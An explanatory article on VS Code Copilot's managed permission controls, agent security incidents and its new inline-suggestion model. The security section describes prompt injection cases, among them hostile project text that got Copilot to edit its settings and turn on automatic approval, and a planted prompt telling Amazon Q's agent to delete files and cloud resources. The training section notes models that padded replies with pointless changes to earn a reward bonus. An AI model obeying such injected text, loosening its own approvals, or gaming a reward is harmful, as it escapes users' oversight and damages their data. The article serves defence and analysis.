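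Some controls work differently on the Copilot harness, which is now the default. If an administrator marks a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, users on the Local harness have to approve every call to it. On the Copilot harness, the same policy removes Allow all from the session's menu, but Assisted permissions or a saved approval can still let the tool run. An administrator who moves a company to the Copilot harness without testing this may believe that people are still approving calls that a model now approves.

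Administrators can deliver managed settings through GitHub's servers, through device management software or in a file on each computer. GitHub's *Configure enterprise managed settings* warns that the file has no effect on machines that never receive it. With GitHub's servers, a computer can keep using outdated rules if it fails to download new ones. Turning on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` prevents this by blocking Copilot in VS Code until a download succeeds, so developers then need a network connection when they start the editor.

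### Agents that don't follow the company's rules

Managed permission rules apply to Copilot sessions on the Agent Host. The Claude and Codex harnesses can't enforce them, so VS Code used to disable both whenever a company applied any Copilot managed setting, even an empty list of rules.

Since version 1.147, administrators can make an exception for `claude`, `codex` or both by listing them under `vscode.allowedHarnesses`, in a file or through device management. According to the release notes, Claude and Codex sessions allowed this way run without Copilot's managed permission, sandbox, MCP and plugin controls.

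So a rule requiring approval for `git push` applies when a developer uses Copilot but not when they switch to Codex. Under its own Default Permissions, Codex prompts the developer before using the internet, which a push requires. But selecting Full Access removes that prompt, and Copilot's rule won't restore it.

The Local harness has a similar gap until its removal in February. VS Code normally routes sessions to the Copilot harness if a company requires the sandbox or has a `deny` rule, but an `ask` rule doesn't trigger this. If a company's only rule is to ask before `git push`, its developers may therefore still be on Local, where agents can push without asking. Setting `vscode.temporaryAllowLocalHarness` to `false` closes this gap, but it also blocks Claude and Codex, even if the administrator has listed them as permitted.

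A company that has to protect its main branch can use GitHub's branch protection as well. GitHub's servers apply it when a push arrives, so it works the same way for every harness and for people typing commands.

### Malicious and vulnerable additions

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server for sending email, had begun copying every message to its developer's address. Earlier versions had worked normally, and a one-line change in version 1.0.16 added the copying. Tool approval would probably not have stopped this, because the user sees what the agent asks the server to do but not what the server adds. A managed allowlist could have blocked the update if it had named an exact earlier version, because command rules must match the full command. GitHub's sample configuration allows one server at `@latest`, which would let a malicious update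 through.

The program `mcp-remote`, which connects local clients to remote MCP servers, had a vulnerability rather than malicious code. In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed that a hostile server could use it to run commands on the user's computer. A rule that allowed only an exact command, including the server's address, would have kept users from connecting to unknown servers. Running `mcp-remote` in the sandbox would have limited the damage from a server that the user's company had approved by mistake.

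That same month, an attacker got a harmful prompt into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. The prompt told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but Amazon said an error in the code prevented it from running. VS Code asks users whether they trust an extension's publisher, but that wouldn't have helped here because the publisher was Amazon. Copilot's managed rules wouldn't have applied to Amazon's agent either. A company could have used VS Code's separate list of allowed extensions to approve only versions it had checked. It could also have given developers cloud logins that couldn't delete important resources.

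In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated. Hostile text in a project could get the agent to edit the project's settings file and turn on automatic approval, after which the agent could run any command without asking. Ten months after the fix, GitHub introduced the managed setting `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, which addresses this attack by keeping VS Code's global automatic approval off even if something changes the user's settings.

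Attackers began targeting skills in early 2026. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones. Most included instructions to install a supposed requirement that was really malware. Copilot's sandbox wouldn't cover a program that users install from their own terminal. Restricting Copilot to reviewed marketplaces and requiring all skills to come in plugins would keep such skills out, provided the marketplace's reviewers read each skill's text as carefully as its code.

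## Changes for people who write code by hand

All twelve items in GitHub's Universe entry are about agents. The VS Code review of the year covers writing code by hand last, under the heading "Still your editor". For people who work this way, the main change of autumn 2026 was a new model for inline suggestions, the code that Copilot offers as they type.

VS Code has two kinds of inline suggestion, according to its documentation. Ghost text is dimmed text at the cursor that continues what the user is writing. A next edit suggestion proposes another change based on the user's recent edits and shows where to make it. The user can press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing. According to VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026), Copilot's models answered more than 61 billion requests for inline suggestions in 90 days, which is about 7,800 a second.

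### From keystroke to suggestion

Copilot used to use three models for code suggestions. One completed the text at the cursor, another rewrote a small window from two lines above the cursor to five lines below it, and a third looked for edits farther away. VS Code always tried the completion model first, and one suggestion could take up to four model calls in a row.

The fixed order sometimes produced the wrong suggestion. In Microsoft's example, a developer working on a program about feeding fish to penguins types `class Fa`. The completion model can only add to those letters, so it suggests `FastingPenguin`. The new model, which does the work of all three, replaces `Fa` with `Fish`.

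Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams explain the new model in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The model's prompt contains recently viewed pieces of code, the current file, the user's latest edits, and the line number and text at the cursor. The cursor details come last because they change with almost every keystroke. The rest of the prompt stays the same for longer, so the server can reuse its earlier processing of that text.

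The model replies with a list of changes, each tied to a file and line. Suppose a developer is renaming a parameter of the date function from `text` to `value` and has typed `val`. The reply could look like this:

```
/project/dates.js:12
-function parseDate(val) {
+function parseDate(value) {
/project/dates.js:15
-  return new Date(text);
+  return new Date(value);
```

The first change only adds letters at the cursor, so VS Code can show it as ghost text. When the developer presses Tab, VS Code shows the second change from its cache without calling the model again.

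If the user is typing what an earlier suggestion proposed, VS Code keeps showing the rest of that suggestion instead of requesting a new one. It also checks the cache for a usable suggestion before making a request. It waits 200 milliseconds before showing a cached suggestion, because one that appears too quickly can interrupt typing. The model can also return no suggestion, as it did in 47% of the recorded editing situations in one of Microsoft's tests.

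An agent can spend minutes on a task, but an inline suggestion is useless once the user has typed past it. A small, specialized model suits inline suggestions better because larger models usually take longer to produce each token and cost more to run. Microsoft's description of the architecture doesn't include the model's size.

VS Code also saves time by guessing how the model's reply will begin, which is usually with the current line unchanged and something added. The model can check several guessed tokens at once, which is faster than writing them one at a time. When Microsoft went back to an older, shorter guess in an experiment, suggestions took 11% longer to appear and users accepted 8% fewer of them.

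### Training one model to replace three

The team first combined the two models for next edits and then added completion. The initial training used 17,454 editing situations, each paired with a good response. In 45% of them, the right response was to make no edit.

Most of the older data contained only one edit per example, so a model trained on it tended to stop after the first change. To make longer examples, the team had its best existing model predict what should follow a recorded edit. It also moved earlier edits from a developer's history into the answer if a judge model classified the edits as belonging together.

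In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each task, and a grader scored each one 1 or 0. Fixed rules rejected faulty changes, such as ones that broke code that had compiled before, and a language model judged the quality of the rest. Training then made attempts that scored above a baseline for their task more likely. For example, if two of the eight attempts passed and the baseline was the average score of 0.25, each passing attempt would count as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25. The team left out tasks that the model almost always passed or failed, because it learned little from them.

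At one point the team gave a bonus for replies with several changes. Some models earned it by adding pointless changes, such as trivial comments, so the team dropped the bonus.

By using the model themselves, team members found another fault that neither the existing benchmarks nor the experiments with users had revealed. When the model repeated a pattern, it sometimes wrote the right code a line or more away from the right place, such as putting a password field before the email field instead of after it. The team added corrected examples, a separate grader for the fault, and a 19-case test to run first on later versions.

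The old completion model was harder to replace than the team had hoped. When the team simply removed it, users accepted 22% fewer suggestions. The team then added many ghost text examples, including some from the old model. GitHub had trained that model on code from nearly 10 million repositories, according to its post *The road to better completions*. A new grader also rejected unfinished suggestions, such as a test without its assertion.

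### Did the suggestions get better?

Microsoft tested the final model in two experiments on randomly chosen users of the Stable version. The comparison group had the previous setup, with one model for next edits and another for completion. In one experiment Microsoft changed only the model, and in the other it also changed how VS Code requests and displays suggestions.

| Change per user | New model only | New model and VS Code changes |
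|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% (not significant) | +4.4% (not significant) |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% | −10.1% |
| Accepted characters still there after 30 seconds | −13.3% | −3.3% (not significant) |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% | −11.0% |

The gain in speed is well supported, but the fall in dismissals is less certain. The p-value for dismissals is 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But each experiment tracked 12 measures, and a standard correction for that lowers the limit to about 0.004. The uncertainty range for retained characters runs from a 9% loss to a 2% gain, so the new setup could still be worse on that measure.

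The best evidence on dismissals comes from a separate test that stopped VS Code from showing ignored ghost text again as a next edit suggestion. Both groups used the same model, and the change cut dismissals by 22%, far more than chance would explain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from VS Code no longer repeating ignored suggestions rather than from better predictions.

With the complete new setup, users dismissed 1.7% of ghost text suggestions, down from 2.4%, and 5.3% of other suggestions, down from 6.9%. These rates count only explicit rejections. Microsoft separately counts suggestions that users ignore by continuing to type.

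In the second part of its September account, the VS Code team reported "measurable improvements in user satisfaction", but the survey results give this claim little support. Microsoft sent the survey to about 200 of the most active users in an internal trial, and 25 replied. Three thought the suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference.

The new model is available to paid Copilot users, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026).

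### How eager Copilot should be

Copilot can fail a user by withholding a useful suggestion or by interrupting with an unwanted one. Suppose a useful suggestion saves *b* seconds, an unwanted one wastes *c* seconds, and *p* is the chance that the user wants the suggestion. Showing it saves time on average if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a useful suggestion saves 6 seconds and an unwanted one wastes 2, *p* must be above 25%. If the user is concentrating on difficult logic, an unwanted suggestion might waste 18 seconds, and *p* would have to be above 75%.

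No single default can suit both situations. GitHub added an eagerness option for next edit suggestions in early 2026, according to its changelog. In October, *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) introduced three levels that the model had learned. Low gives fewer and smaller suggestions, medium keeps the default behaviour, and high gives more frequent suggestions and larger edits where they fit the task. The levels guide the model but don't set strict limits.

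Their demonstration starts from one line of Python:

```python
class ModelManager:
```

On low, Copilot builds the class through five small suggestions, and the developer decides which methods to add and what errors to check for. On high, it makes three larger suggestions that anticipate some of those decisions. One of them could contain a method like this:

```python
def remove(self, name):
    if name not in self.models:
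        raise KeyError(name)
    del self.models[name]
```

The check saves typing if the developer wants an error when someone removes a missing model. If the program should ignore the request instead, the developer has to notice the check and delete it. So high eagerness suits familiar patterns better than code whose behaviour the developer hasn't decided yet.

To train the levels, Steenhoek and Abdullaev measured how many characters a suggestion changes. A withheld suggestion changes none, so the measure covers both how often the model makes suggestions and their size. They collected good responses to the same prompt from several versions of the model and sorted them by this measure into low, medium and high examples. The trained model uses low or high if the prompt includes a short label for that level, and medium if there is no label.

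This method required several versions of the model, and the team would have had to repeat the work for each new base model. Steenhoek and Abdullaev then combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from feedback on its own responses. They wanted to add the low and high levels to a new model without changing its default behaviour.

### A new look and a Markdown editor

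VS Code itself also looks different. Lee Murray's *Modernizing the VS Code UI*, which VS Code published on October 15, describes how developers' feedback on layout density, editor tabs, themes and responsiveness was shaping the new interface. Density matters most to people who spend the day reading code, because extra space around buttons and tabs leaves room for fewer lines, and changing the colour theme doesn't recover that space.

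The other addition is an editor for Markdown, a plain-text format in which, for example, two asterisks on either side of a word make it bold. Programmers use Markdown for project documentation and for many of the instructions they write for agents. VS Code users previously had to edit the symbols and look at a separate preview to see the result. With the new editor, which Microsoft added in August 2026, they can edit the formatted page directly, much as in a word processor, according to WinFuture's *Visual Studio Code wird zum vollwertigen Markdown-Editor* (2026). Anyone who prefers the symbols should be able to switch a file back to the text editor with the command `View: Reopen Editor With...`.

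### Complaints and off switches

Microsoft introduced eagerness levels in response to a GitHub discussion in which some developers wanted fewer inline suggestions and others wanted Copilot to do more. The complaints in the survey on the new model were more specific. Of the 16 people who commented, six described suggestions that took over the Tab or Enter key, appeared while they were typing or were hard to dismiss. Two described repetitive suggestions, and one said that suggestions restored deleted text. These comments answered a question about problems, so the numbers don't show how common the problems are.

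Users of Visual Studio, the older development environment, had made a similar complaint. Microsoft (2025) responded by adding options to show completions only after a pause in typing or only when the user asks for them.

People who don't use agents could also object that the editor is no longer Microsoft's priority, and the twelve Universe items support that objection. But Microsoft did a lot of work on typing code while building the new model. It merged 113 sets of changes to VS Code that improved or supported inline suggestions, though these are also an AI feature.

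Users can turn off AI features one by one. The settings below come from VS Code's *AI settings reference* and an older VS Code list:

| What the user wants to stop | Setting |
|---|---|
| Inline suggestions in particular languages | `github.copilot.enable` |
| Completions that appear automatically | `github.copilot.editor.enableAutoCompletions` |
| Copilot commands among the editor's suggested fixes | `github.copilot.editor.enableCodeActions` |
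| Automatic suggestions when renaming something | `github.copilot.renameSuggestions.triggerAutomatically` |
| The chat menu at the top of the window | `chat.commandCenter.enabled` |

Three survey respondents complained about suggestions in Markdown or other prose. They can keep Copilot for code and turn it off for Markdown with this entry in the settings file:

```json
"github.copilot.enable": { "*": true, "markdown": false }
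```

Some setting names date from when Copilot was a separate extension, so a user who can't find one can search the settings for "Copilot". Users can disable and hide all of Copilot's built-in features at once, including chat and inline suggestions, by turning on `chat.disableAIFeatures`, which Microsoft added in 2025.
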